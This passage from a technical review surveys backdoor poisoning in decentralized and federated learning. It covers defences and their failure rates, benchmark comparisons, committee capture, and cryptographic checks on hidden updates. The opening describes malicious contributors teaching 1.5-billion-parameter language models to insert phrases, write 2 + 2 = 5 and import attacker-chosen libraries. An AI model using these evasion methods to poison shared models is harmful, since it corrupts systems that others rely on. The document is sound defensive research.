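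When one of four contributors was malicious, the three honest models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, learned within about 40 training steps to insert an arbitrary phrase in almost every solution. They also learned to write 2 + 2 = 5 about 90% of the time when that sum came up, and to import a library chosen by the attacker in over half of their code. The phrase and the library need no trigger, so they are better described as general poisoning than as backdoors. The false sum is closer to a backdoor because it appears only when a problem calls for that calculation.

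Robust averaging cannot stop this attack because the contributors never average their models. Every contributor receives every answer, so the attack does not weaken with distance from the attacker. Its effect depends instead on the share of answers that come from attackers, so one attacker among four contributors has the same effect as two among eight.

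## Can peers keep backdoors out without seeing the whole network?

Peers can apply many server defences to the updates they receive, but each peer has far fewer updates to compare. Suppose five of 36 participants are malicious. A server that sees every update has 31 honest ones to set against five. On a torus with the attackers at random positions, an honest peer has a 9% chance that at least two of its four neighbours are malicious. About three of the 31 honest peers would then have no honest majority among their neighbours. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, point to the same problem. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for participants that may send anything at all.)

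A peer has its own training data and a model it trained itself, so most decentralized defences compare neighbours with these instead of with a majority. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* that attackers can never manipulate this baseline. But *BackDFL* reports that malicious updates gradually contaminate the peer's own model as they spread, which makes later malicious updates look normal.

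Suppose a peer gives half the weight to its own model and half to the average of ten neighbours. One parameter is 2.0 in the models of the peer and seven honest neighbours, and 3.0 in the three malicious models. If the peer accepts all ten, the neighbours' average is 2.3 and the peer's new value is 2.15, so its distance from the malicious models falls from 1.0 to 0.85. The baseline stays clean only if the peer rejects every malicious update or its own training removes the change.

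### Limiting how far neighbours can pull a model

Syros and colleagues first tried two defences designed for a central server on a network of 60 peers, 10% of them malicious. One was a trimmed mean, in which each peer dropped the highest and lowest value of every parameter before averaging the rest. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time. The peers had twelve neighbours on average, so many probably had more than one malicious neighbour, and dropping one value at each end was not enough.

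Clipping all updates with one limit did little better, because a limit tight enough to stop malicious neighbours also stops a peer from learning from its own data. With a limit of 0.25, the attack success rate fell to 40%, but accuracy on normal digits also fell sharply. Limits of 0.5 and 1 gave little protection, and with a limit of 0.05 the model did not learn at all.

They therefore limit neighbours' updates to 0.1 and the peer's own update to 1. If a peer averages its update with twelve neighbours' updates, one attacker can move the peer's model by at most 0.1/13, or about 0.008, per round. The peer's own training can move it ten times as far. After 200 rounds, the attack success rate was zero and accuracy was 96%.

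On CIFAR-10, the peers needed about 50 rounds before their models were similar enough to learn from one another, and tight clipping could prevent the models from becoming that similar. Syros and colleagues turned clipping off for those rounds, which also left the peers without a defence. When Biswas and colleagues retested the method on handwritten characters, a backdoor planted during those rounds persisted, so they clipped from the start. The attack still succeeded 57.7% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 25% to 29% of the time, and accuracy was lower than with no defence.

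The retest used the published limits, which Syros and colleagues had found by trial and error on other networks, so other limits might work better. But there is no rule for choosing them, and peers cannot measure the success of a backdoor they don't know about. Syros and colleagues also left attackers who know the defence to future work.

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, limit the distance between two peers' models instead of the size of each update. Peer $i$ computes

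$$\theta_i^{t+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\Big(\theta_i^t + \mathrm{clip}(\theta_j^t - \theta_i^t,\ \tau_i)\Big)$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the usual mixing weight and clip shrinks the difference to length $\tau_i$ if it is longer. As *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) puts it geometrically, the peer moves every model it receives onto or inside a ball centred on its own.

Suppose a peer on a ring holds 2.0, its honest neighbour sends 2.1, its malicious neighbour sends 7.0, and $\tau$ is 0.3. The peer treats the 7.0 as 2.3 and computes (2.0 + 2.1 + 2.3) / 3 = 2.13, whereas a plain average would give 3.7. However, the ball is centred on the peer's current value, so an attacker that stays 0.3 above that value adds 0.1 to it in every round. The value keeps rising until honest neighbours and honest training pull it down by the same amount each round.

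The method comes with a guarantee. If the average squared distance of the honest models from their mean is at most $\rho^2$, then after one round their average squared distance from that same mean is at most

$$\left(1 - \gamma + c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}\right)^2 \rho^2$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how well connected the honest peers are to one another, from 0 (disconnected) to 1 (a complete graph), $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest total weight that any honest peer gives to malicious neighbours, and $c$ is a constant. The number of attackers in the whole network does not appear in the formula, so one attacker linked to everyone can do more harm than many attackers at the edge. If $\gamma$ is below $c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}$, the formula no longer guarantees that the honest peers move closer together.

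He and colleagues show that no rule can fully solve this problem. In one example, two tightly knit groups of honest peers, A and B, are joined by a single link, and one attacker is linked to both. Everyone in A holds the value 0.

- In the first case, everyone in B also holds 0, and the attacker pretends to belong to a third group whose members all hold 1. The honest average is 0.
- In the second case, everyone in B holds 1, and the attacker pretends to belong to a group that holds 0. The honest average is 0.5.

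In both cases, group A sees one link to a group with 0 and one to a group with 1, so any rule it follows must give a wrong answer in at least one case. A server would have direct contact with everyone in B and could count them.

In the same layout, rejecting models merely for being unusual can shut out honest peers. He and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 to group A and 5 to 9 to group B, with no attackers. Three robust rules left group A at 50% accuracy. Each peer in A saw at most one model from B, which was outnumbered and looked like an outlier, so the rules discarded it. ClippedGossip instead shrank the difference between the models and did as well as plain averaging. Adding one more random link between the groups did not help the three rules by itself, but all three passed 50% when peers also averaged the received models in random batches before applying the rule.

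The main experiments by He and colleagues test attacks that make a model worse in general. A backdoor is harder to stop by clipping because it may need only small changes to the model. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, Yang and Ghaderi (2024) have each peer remove suspicious models received from its neighbours, then clip the rest. However, the removal step could again discard models from honest peers with unusual data.

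### Accepting only some neighbours

UBAR, the defence by Guo and colleagues, selects neighbours in two stages:

1. The peer finds the neighbours whose models are closest to its own, keeping as many as it believes to be honest.
2. It tests those models on a batch of its own data and keeps the ones whose loss is no higher than its own. If there are none, it keeps the one with the lowest loss.

The peer then averages the chosen models, mixes the result with its own model, and takes a training step. Suppose a peer has ten neighbours and expects 40% of them to be honest. It picks the four models closest to its own, whose losses are 0.45, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.60. If its own loss is 0.50, it keeps the first two because their losses are lower.

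Guo and colleagues tested attackers that sent random numbers, reversed the signs of their parameters, or disguised a harmful update as a normal one. Even when half of the peers were malicious, UBAR trained a good model, while the other defences failed. UBAR is also fast because it tests only a few models on one batch. A round of aggregation took 0.55 seconds, compared with 4.36 seconds for Krum.

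The second stage is much less useful against a backdoor. A well-made backdoored model works normally on clean data, so it could easily be the one with a loss of 0.45. Honest neighbours with different data may fail the test because their models have not learned to fit this peer's data. Guo and colleagues mainly assume IID data. UBAR, under its earlier name MOZI, was one of the three rules that got stuck at 50% in the test with two groups of digits. A peer also needs to know what share of its neighbours is honest. If the share is unknown, Guo and colleagues recommend assuming that only one neighbour is honest, which wastes most of what the peer could learn from the others.

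BALANCE, from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), is simpler. A peer compares each neighbour's model with its own and accepts it if the distance is below a threshold. *BackDFL* adds a version with an adaptive threshold, called ABALANCE:

$$\tau_t = \frac{\min\big(\mathrm{median}(d) + \sigma,\ \tau_{t-1}\big)}{1 + \gamma\,\sigma\,\lambda(t)}$$

The list $d$ contains the distances to all the neighbours, and $\sigma$ is their median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a distance and the median. The denominator tightens the threshold as training goes on, at a rate controlled by $\gamma$ (here a constant) and $\lambda(t)$.

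If the distances are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.25 and 3.0, the median is 1.2 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. The threshold is 1.3 before any tightening, so the peer accepts the first four models and rejects the fifth. It would therefore accept an attacker's model at a distance of 1.25. The threshold can also never rise, so an honest peer whose model moves away late in training may be permanently excluded.

In DFL-Dual, by Sun and colleagues, each peer groups its neighbours by similarity and builds up trust in them from its own point of view. The method is meant to work even when most of a peer's neighbours are malicious. Like other similarity-based methods, it has trouble when honest models differ a lot.

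### Thirteen defences under stronger attacks

The studies behind these rules mostly used simple attacks. *BackDFL*, published in August 2026, compares 13 defences against stronger ones. Its standard network has 20 peers, each with ten neighbours. Three peers (15%) are malicious and poison a quarter of their data, usually during a limited number of rounds. The attacks include Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in rarely changed parameters, and A3FL and IBA, which optimise the trigger.

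The benchmark reports the attack success rate at the worst-affected honest peer, whereas Biswas and colleagues, Syros and colleagues and most others report the mean. If a backdoor works 5% of the time at 16 honest peers and 90% of the time at the seventeenth, the mean is 10% but the worst case is 90%. A defence therefore tends to look weaker in the benchmark than in those studies.

| Attack | Mean over defences, IID data | Mean over defences, non-IID data |
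|---|---|---|
| IBA | 57% | 74% |
| A3FL | 33% | 52% |
| Neurotoxin | 22% | 35% |

These means cover all 13 defences on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The next table gives the non-IID results for the peer defences and two server defences that each peer applied to its own neighbours. The last column averages the published results over both datasets, both data splits and all three attacks.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: Neurotoxin | CIFAR-10: A3FL | CIFAR-10: IBA | Signs: Neurotoxin | Signs: A3FL | Signs: IBA | Average, all tests |
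|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClippedGossip | 69% | 39% | 81% | 83% | 90% | 87% | 68% |
| UBAR | 23% | 82% | 81% | 7% | 26% | 40% | 37% |
| BALANCE | 55% | 50% | 86% | 51% | 46% | 57% | 52% |
| ABALANCE | 49% | 49% | 91% | 10% | 7% | 37% | 35% |
| DFL-Dual | 21% | 34% | 82% | 46% | 80% | 77% | 40% |
| Multi-Krum | 21% | 78% | 79% | 77% | 85% | 84% | 47% |
| FLAME | 24% | 44% | 88% | 6% | 36% | 68% | 36% |

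IBA succeeded at least 67.7% of the time against every defence on CIFAR-10, even with IID data. Some of that success may not come from poisoning, because IBA's trigger can fool even a clean CIFAR-10 model. *BackDFL* also attributes the defences' failure to the dataset, since several of them stopped IBA on IID traffic signs.

ClippedGossip did worst overall, which suggests that limiting distance alone does not stop a backdoor that needs only a small change. Unlike the original tests of BALANCE, the benchmark starts every peer from a different random model. This could disadvantage rules based on distance, because honest models begin far apart.

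ABALANCE had the lowest average, but its lead over FLAME and UBAR is one or two points, and the same researchers designed both the method and the benchmark. UBAR's protection reduced accuracy. With non-IID data, its worst peer classified only 80% to 83% of normal traffic signs correctly, compared with about 93% under ABALANCE.

To compare systems with and without a server, the researchers tested the Neurotoxin attack on phone-sensor records of human movement. Against a defence called SPP, the backdoor's success rate rose from about 20% with a server to nearly 100% among peers. DeepSight and weak differential privacy, which had given little protection with a server, also failed almost completely. Multi-Krum and FLAME still helped, but the backdoor succeeded more often than it had with a server. The results among peers were measured only on the worst peer, which exaggerates the effect of removing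 the server, but an increase as large as SPP's is hard to explain by that alone.

The graph also affected both the undefended peaks, which ranged from 65.3% to 97.8%, and how well the defences worked. Only ABALANCE and UBAR removed the backdoor on all six graphs, within six rounds of the end of the attack. The trimmed mean removed it at once on five graphs, but on the small-world graph the final success rate was still 43.9%. Norm clipping and DeepSight recovered within 24 rounds on the ring but did not recover on graphs with more shortcuts. The ring had the highest undefended peak, but these weak defences may have recovered there because the backdoor had not spread far. The tests used an easy task and the weakest of the three attacks, so a peer cannot assume that ABALANCE or UBAR would do as well elsewhere.

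### Comparing suspected triggers

All the neighbours of an attacker receive its update, and they can compare what they find in it. In May 2026, Biswas and colleagues used this idea in ARGUS, a defence for image classifiers. Each honest peer looks for a trigger in every model it receives and asks others to confirm it before rejecting the model:

1. For each class, the peer calculates which pixels would most easily push the received model from another class towards that one. This gives it a candidate trigger.
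2. It improves the candidate over a few steps and tests it on a handful of its own images, at most one per class. If the best candidate changes the model's answer to its target class more than half of the time, the peer flags the update.
3. It asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. They reply with their own candidate triggers or report nothing suspicious.
4. It rejects the update if at least $\kappa$ of them found a trigger similar enough to its own. Otherwise it accepts the update.
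5. After two confirmed rejections in a row, the sender becomes a suspect. One more rejection within the next three rounds leads to permanent exclusion.

The third step is needed because models from honest peers often look suspicious. If a peer has mostly pictures of cats, its model tends to predict "cat", and a neighbour may find a pattern that makes the model label almost any image "cat". But another neighbour, searching with different images, will probably find a different pattern. If the peer has planted a trigger, such as a square in the bottom-right corner, both neighbours tend to find a pattern in that corner.

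To compare two candidates, a peer keeps the strongest 5% of the pixels in each and computes their structural similarity, a standard measure of whether two images have the same layout. Biswas and colleagues set the threshold before training by generating 10,000 pairs of smooth random patterns and taking the similarity that only 1% of the pairs exceed. The threshold for CIFAR-10 is 0.42. Setting it requires no knowledge of the attack or the training data, unlike setting the limits in two-bound clipping.

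In the main tests, two of 16 peers were malicious, and every peer had three neighbours. The attackers used a small square as their backdoor trigger, vouched for each other, and tried to frame honest peers by reporting random triggers. Each cell gives accuracy on normal images, then the mean attack success rate. The "perfect filter" rejects every malicious update and no others.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, very uneven data | CIFAR-10, less uneven data | Handwritten characters | Photographs in 200 classes |
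|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% / 78.0% | 43.2% / 72.4% | 69.4% / 99.8% | 28.3% / 46.9% |
| Two-bound clipping | 31.0% / 29.3% | 38.4% / 24.9% | 68.0% / 57.7% | 20.0% / 9.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 41.5% / 17.8% | 47.4% / 15.1% | 73.2% / 0.0% | 37.3% / 0.0% |
| ARGUS | 45.6% / 6.9% | 53.3% / 1.7% | 72.8% / 0.0% | 43.3% / 0.0% |
| Perfect filter | 48.4% / 0.1% | 54.7% / 0.1% | 73.5% / 0.0% | 48.2% / 0.0% |

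Biswas and colleagues summarise this as a reduction from over 70% to below 7%, which is correct for every column but the last, where the undefended rate was only 46.9%. On the most uneven data, peers that acted on their own suspicions rejected 82% of all updates and lost 13 points of accuracy compared with the perfect filter. When peers asked their neighbours to confirm their suspicions, they rejected only 14%. When the data were IID, the much simpler Multi-Krum did just as well as ARGUS.

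ARGUS also held the attack success rate to 1.7% when attackers moved the square to a new random position every round. Triggers of other shapes and in other positions succeeded somewhat more often on CIFAR-10, up to 13.1% of the time for a cross in the centre.

### When confirmation fails

ARGUS assumes that every peer has at least $\kappa + 1$ honest neighbours. With $\kappa = 1$, if one honest neighbour flags an attacker, another can confirm it. Biswas and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails by placing two attackers side by side on a ring of 16 peers. Each attacker had only one honest neighbour, so no second honest neighbour could confirm a flag. The backdoor worked 48.5% of the time at those two honest peers and 5.7% of the time at the rest. A mean over all the peers would largely hide this local damage.

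Raising $\kappa$, the number of confirmations required, makes it harder to frame an honest peer but easier for an attacker to escape detection. When the researchers required three confirmations on a complete graph of eight peers, half of them malicious, ARGUS caught only 16.4% of malicious updates, and the attack success rate was 26%.

Peers must also know who their neighbours' neighbours are and be able to contact them. An honest peer that picks up the backdoor may be excluded permanently along with the attacker. Biswas and colleagues accept this because an infected peer would otherwise keep spreading the backdoor.

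The most restrictive assumption is that the trigger is a small pattern that the attackers share and add to an image. This excludes semantic triggers, such as the green cars in the original backdoor experiments. Peers cannot compare semantic triggers pixel by pixel, and Biswas and colleagues leave them as an open problem.

The search also made rounds take 3.7 times as long on handwritten characters and 9 times as long on the photographs in 200 classes, although the extra messages were tiny. The peer repeats the search for every class, so a word predictor with tens of thousands of possible answers would need a different method even if this one could find triggers in text.

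### Do the two studies conflict?

*BackDFL* concludes that existing defences fail when as few as 15% of peers are malicious, while Biswas and colleagues report that the ARGUS defence succeeds almost completely when 12.5% are. The results are compatible, because *BackDFL* does not test ARGUS, and Biswas and colleagues do not test it against the A3FL or IBA attacks.

Both studies include Multi-Krum, so their results can be roughly compared. On CIFAR-10 with similarly uneven data, Biswas and colleagues measured a mean success rate of 15.1% for a fixed square trigger. At the worst-affected peer, *BackDFL* reports 20.5% for Neurotoxin, 77.6% for A3FL and 79.3% for IBA. The networks and measures differ, but the type of attack seems to account for most of the gap. Biswas and colleagues' attackers also ignored everyone else's updates, which made them easier for Multi-Krum to detect.

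ARGUS might do better than Multi-Krum against A3FL because it searches for the trigger instead of unusual parameters. But it might fail if the optimised trigger is not a compact patch, or if clean models already respond to it. Until someone tests this, the evidence supports ARGUS only against fixed, visible patches in networks where attackers are few and spread out.

### Ledgers and committees

Peers could also see every update, as a central server would. If all peers can communicate with one another, secure broadcast protocols can guarantee that all honest peers hold identical copies of every update, as He and colleagues note. This prevents an attacker from sending different models to different neighbours and lets each peer apply a defence to the whole set.

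Giving every peer a copy of every other peer's model takes as many model transfers as a complete graph, or 1,260 per round for 36 peers, not counting the messages needed to check that the copies agree. He and colleagues point out that authenticating messages with digital signatures requires communication that grows with the square of the number of peers. It also requires every peer to have a unique identity known to all the others.

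A shared ledger, such as a blockchain, can reduce the traffic by storing only a short fingerprint of each model. The fingerprints would prove whether a sender gave everyone the same model, but somebody would still have to examine the models themselves for backdoors.

An elected committee could do this for the whole network. If seven of the 36 peers each receive the other 35 updates, that takes 245 transfers, plus those needed to send out the result. The committee can run Multi-Krum or FLAME on all 36 updates, and it has the same weaknesses as a server running them. Its members also see every peer's individual update.

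Attackers may also win control of the committee. Suppose five of the 36 peers are malicious, and the network draws seven members at random every round. The attackers have a 0.27% chance of a majority in any one round, but a 24% chance of getting at least one in 100 rounds. With a majority, they can replace every peer's model at once, which no single peer on a torus could do with an update of ordinary size. A permanent committee avoids repeated draws but is much like a central server.

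False identities make random selection much less safe. If the attackers add ten fake peers to the same network, they win a majority in 14% of rounds. He and colleagues say that truly decentralized protection sometimes relies on heavyweight systems, such as blockchains or ways to prove that each account belongs to a different person. A consortium of hospitals that can agree on its members may also be able to agree on one of them to run a server.

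## Can one system resist both backdoors and data theft?

Filters against backdoors inspect each client's update, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Suppose four clients each send one number. In one round they send 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6. In another they send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.4, where the 5.4 comes from an attacker that has magnified its update. Both sets add up to 6.0. A server that sees the individual values can clip or reject the 5.4. With secure aggregation, it learns only the total, so it cannot tell the two rounds apart. It can ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client won't.

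Some defences need only the total of the updates. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples: CRFL, which adds noise to the shared model, and SparseFed, which changes only the parameters with the largest entries in the total. Further training on clean data needs only the finished model, but it erases only backdoors that changed the model slightly, so Fenaux and colleagues paired it with a filter. Most other filters need some way to check updates without revealing them.

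### Proving that an update is small

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, have each client attach a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The client first sends a commitment to every parameter of its update. A commitment hides a value but prevents the client from changing it later. For a value $w$ and a random number $r$, it is the pair

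$$(g^w h^r,\ g^r)$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public and nobody can feasibly work out $w$ or $r$ from the result. Multiplying all the clients' commitments adds up the exponents, which gives a commitment to the total. The clients then help the server remove the sum of the random numbers, and the server finds the total by searching, since it is a fairly small number.

The proof shows that the update's size, measured by the sum of its squared values, is below a limit. The client also has to prove that each value is small, because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wraps at 100, a value of 10 has a square of 100, which wraps to 0 and passes any limit.

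For an update with 262,000 parameters, the proof took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 on a slower one. The client had to send 75 MB, 72 times as much as without protection. Computing time and data sent both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, each client training ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million parameters, would need nearly two hours on the fast machine and would send 3.3 GB in every round.

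A faster version limits each parameter separately and checks only a random sample, which the server picks after receiving the commitments. This cut the client's time from 154 seconds to 9. The method assumes that a successful attack has to break the limit in at least 0.5% of the parameters. Checking about 3,700 of the 262,000 parameters would miss such an attack only once in 100 million tries. But the check would miss, 87% of the time, an update that breaks the limit in only ten parameters. Lycklama and colleagues say they cannot rule out such an attack, though they think it would have to be extremely sophisticated.

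The proof makes clipping possible under secure aggregation, but it doesn't stop backdoors that survive clipping. Lycklama and colleagues set the limit at 1.5 times the median update size that clients report, and let an attacker control one of the 30 or 40 clients in every round. The backdoor succeeded less than 10% of the time when it targeted common inputs, such as ordinary sevens. For rare inputs, its success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds on digits and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. Adding a pixel pattern to common images made them behave like rare ones, and the attack then worked on the common images too.

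RoFL also lets one client block training, because the server has to abandon a round if the total contains an invalid update. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) removes the invalid updates and finishes the round. A committee of clients holds pieces of the keys that unlock the total, and leaves out the pieces from clients whose proofs fail. The system is designed for small models and was tested with up to about 16,000 parameters. Ma and colleagues also object that RoFL has no formal proof of privacy against a malicious server once clients attach their proofs. The lack of a formal proof doesn't show that RoFL can be attacked, however, and Armadillo itself guarantees privacy only if the server follows the protocol.

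### Letting clients or a second server do the checking

In EIFFeL, clients check one another's updates without seeing them. Each client splits its update into shares. For example, a client with the value 5 picks a random line that starts at 5 when $x = 0$, such as $5 + 2x$. It gives three other clients the line's heights at $x = 1$, 2 and 3 as shares, which are 7, 9 and 11. One height does not reveal where the line starts, but two do. A client with the value 3 might use $3 + 4x$ and hand out 7, 11 and 15. If each recipient adds its two shares, the results are 14, 20 and 26, which lie on a line that starts at 8, the total of the two private values.

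With curves instead of lines, more clients have to collude to recover a value. The clients also receive shares of a proof that the update passes a test, and each reports the result of a calculation on its shares to the server. The server gets more reports than it needs, so it can correct false ones as long as fewer than a third of the clients are malicious.

EIFFeL can run any test that checks one update at a time, such as a test of the update's size or of its direction compared with an update that the server computed on clean data. It cannot run the median or Krum, which compare clients with one another. An earlier system, BREA, ran Multi-Krum on hidden updates, but it revealed the distance between every pair of them. With 250 clients, it also took 18.5 times as long as EIFFeL.

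Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reduced overhead by compressing each update to between 1,000 and 10,000 numbers, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 7%. In two backdoor tests, 5% of clients tried to make the model classify sevens as ones or green cars as birds. On the digits, the filters worked about as well as they would on visible updates. Lycklama and colleagues class both targets as common inputs, which are the easiest to protect, so the tests provide little evidence about rare inputs or optimised triggers.

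*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses two servers run by separate organisations. A client with the value 5 might send 18 to one and −13 to the other. Each server adds up what it receives, and the two sums add up to the total. The servers check each update's size by calculating on their halves and exchanging messages. The client can predict those messages, so it sends a fingerprint of them in advance. An honest server can then tell if the other deviates to learn something private.

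| System | What it can check | Test | Time per round | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Size | 48 clients, 273,000 parameters | 2,229 s | No client sends an invalid update |
| Armadillo | Size | 1,000 simulated clients, 1,000 to 16,000 parameters | 37–55 s | The server follows the protocol |
| EIFFeL | Any test of one update | 100 clients, 1,000 to 10,000 numbers each | 2.4–20.5 s | Under a third of clients are malicious |
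| ELSA | Size, and some other tests of one update | 48 clients, 273,000 parameters | 7.3 s | The servers do not collude |

Only RoFL and ELSA have comparable tests. The comparison that makes ELSA 305 times as fast overstates ELSA's speed advantage, because it uses an extrapolated time for RoFL's slow version. RoFL's other version, which checks a random sample, took about 110 seconds. ELSA is 15 times as fast as that version, though the two enforce different kinds of limit.

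ELSA keeps updates private if at least one of its two servers is honest, but it guarantees a correct result only if both are. A single dishonest server could therefore add a backdoor to the combined update.

The harder problem may be finding a second organisation to run the other server. Rathee and colleagues point to Firefox, which has used a similar arrangement to collect usage statistics. Lycklama and colleagues report from discussions with companies that organisations have struggled to set up such an arrangement, even with an outside non-profit. *TAPAS* (2026) reduces the second server's work. With 100 clients, that server needed 0.16 seconds of computing, compared with 3.73 in ELSA. However, the size check in *TAPAS* can let through an update slightly over the limit.

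### Trusted hardware and sums over groups

Trusted hardware would let the system compare updates with each other instead of only testing each one separately. A program in a sealed part of a processor, like the one Google uses to add up updates and noise, could decrypt every update, run Multi-Krum or FLAME, and release only the filtered average. Memory could become a problem, because Multi-Krum compares all the updates, whereas a plain average needs only a running total. For ResNet-18, 1,000 updates take up about 47 GB at four bytes per parameter. The filter would also be no better at catching backdoors than on an ordinary server, so IBA's optimised trigger would probably still succeed. If the code is public so that clients can check it, attackers could also read it and learn which filter they have to evade.

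A compromise with less overhead is to run secure aggregation within small groups. The server receives one sum per group and can take the median of those sums or discard unusual ones. Smaller groups make this filtering more reliable but hide each client among fewer others. For example, suppose ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server assigns groups at random. With groups of five, about eight of the 20 groups contain an attacker. With groups of ten, about seven of the ten do, which is too many for the median because it needs a majority of groups to be honest.

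Taking the median of group sums is effectively median-of-means, the rule that Fenaux and colleagues defeated with two malicious clients out of 20. Changing the groups every round also creates a privacy risk. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which a server inferred clients' data by comparing sums over many rounds.

### What noise does for both problems

Hiding individual updates still leaves the total, from which a server can recover data if it sends out a crafted model. Differential privacy limits what the total reveals, and the same guarantee limits backdoors. Let $p$ be the chance that the finished model gives the attacker's output on some triggered input when every client is honest. If $k$ clients are malicious, that chance is at most

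$$e^{k\varepsilon}\, p$$

ignoring the small allowance $\delta$. Suppose $p$ is 0.1% and $\varepsilon$ is 1. One attacker can raise the chance to at most 0.27%, three to 2.0% and five to 15%. With seven, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits anything. At an $\varepsilon$ of 4.5, about the strongest guarantee among Google's documented keyboard models, one attacker can reach 9% and two already make the bound useless.

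This is a worst-case limit, and real attacks may be much less successful. In the digit experiments by Lycklama and colleagues, which used a size limit without noise, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero when attackers made up 6.6% of the participants in each round, but above 50% when they made up 26.7%.

The bound applies only if no client's influence exceeds the clipping limit. Under secure aggregation the server cannot clip updates itself, so it needs a system such as RoFL or ELSA to enforce the limit. ELSA's servers can also add the noise to the total before they reveal it. If the clients add the noise instead, malicious ones can leave out their share.

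In a consortium of hospitals, the differential privacy guarantee usually covers a single patient rather than a whole hospital. It protects patients but does not stop a hospital from planting a backdoor. A malicious hospital with 1,000 patients counts as 1,000 attackers in the formula, and nothing forces it to add noise during its own training.

Lycklama and colleagues explain why noise might help against rare-input backdoors in particular. Large networks memorise unusual examples, which lets an attacker detect that a record was in the training data or plant a backdoor that honest clients never correct. Noise reduces memorisation, so it should make both attacks harder. But the model has to memorise some unusual examples to serve people whose data are unusual, so noise would probably reduce accuracy most for them.

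### Why the conflict is harder for peers

Robust rules that favour a peer's own model can make its updates more revealing, because the updates then reflect more of its own data. Suppose one peer's data push a parameter up by 1 in every round, while its four neighbours stay at 0. With a plain average of the five models, the value it sends settles at 1.25. If it gives half the weight to its own model to guard against malicious neighbours, the value settles at 2. If it rejects all its neighbours' models, the value grows by 1 every round.

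Without a central server, inspecting models for backdoors also conflicts more directly with keeping them private. Two defences from 2026, ARGUS and ABALANCE, need to read each neighbour's model directly. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing a peer only the sum of its neighbours' updates, though colluding peers can sometimes recover individual updates by comparing overlapping sums.

Peers could attach proofs that their hidden updates are within a size limit, but such a limit does little in a small neighbourhood. One malicious neighbour on a torus supplies a fifth of the average, even if its update is no larger than anyone else's. To reduce that share to the 6.6% at which the digit backdoor failed, a peer would need to average about 15 models. With 36 peers, that means 504 model transfers per round, compared with 144 on a torus and 72 through a server. The proofs add to this traffic.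 On a complete graph, each peer would send 75 MB to each of 35 others, or 2.6 GB per round, for a model with only 262,000 parameters. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that private configurations need a complete graph, which removes the practical reason for doing without a server.

Researchers have not settled whether a better design is possible. A 2025 survey by Li and colleagues lists provably robust protocols as an unmet need both with and without a server. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) identifies only one of 16 surveys as trying to cover both privacy and security, although its table lists attacks and defences of both kinds for several others.

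Peers could also borrow ELSA's approach and pick two peers at random each round to act as the servers. If five of the 36 peers are malicious and collude, they hold both positions in 1.6% of rounds and can then read every update. The chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is 80%. They hold at least one position, which is enough to corrupt the total, in 26% of rounds. Using a fixed pair of trusted peers instead would amount to having two servers.
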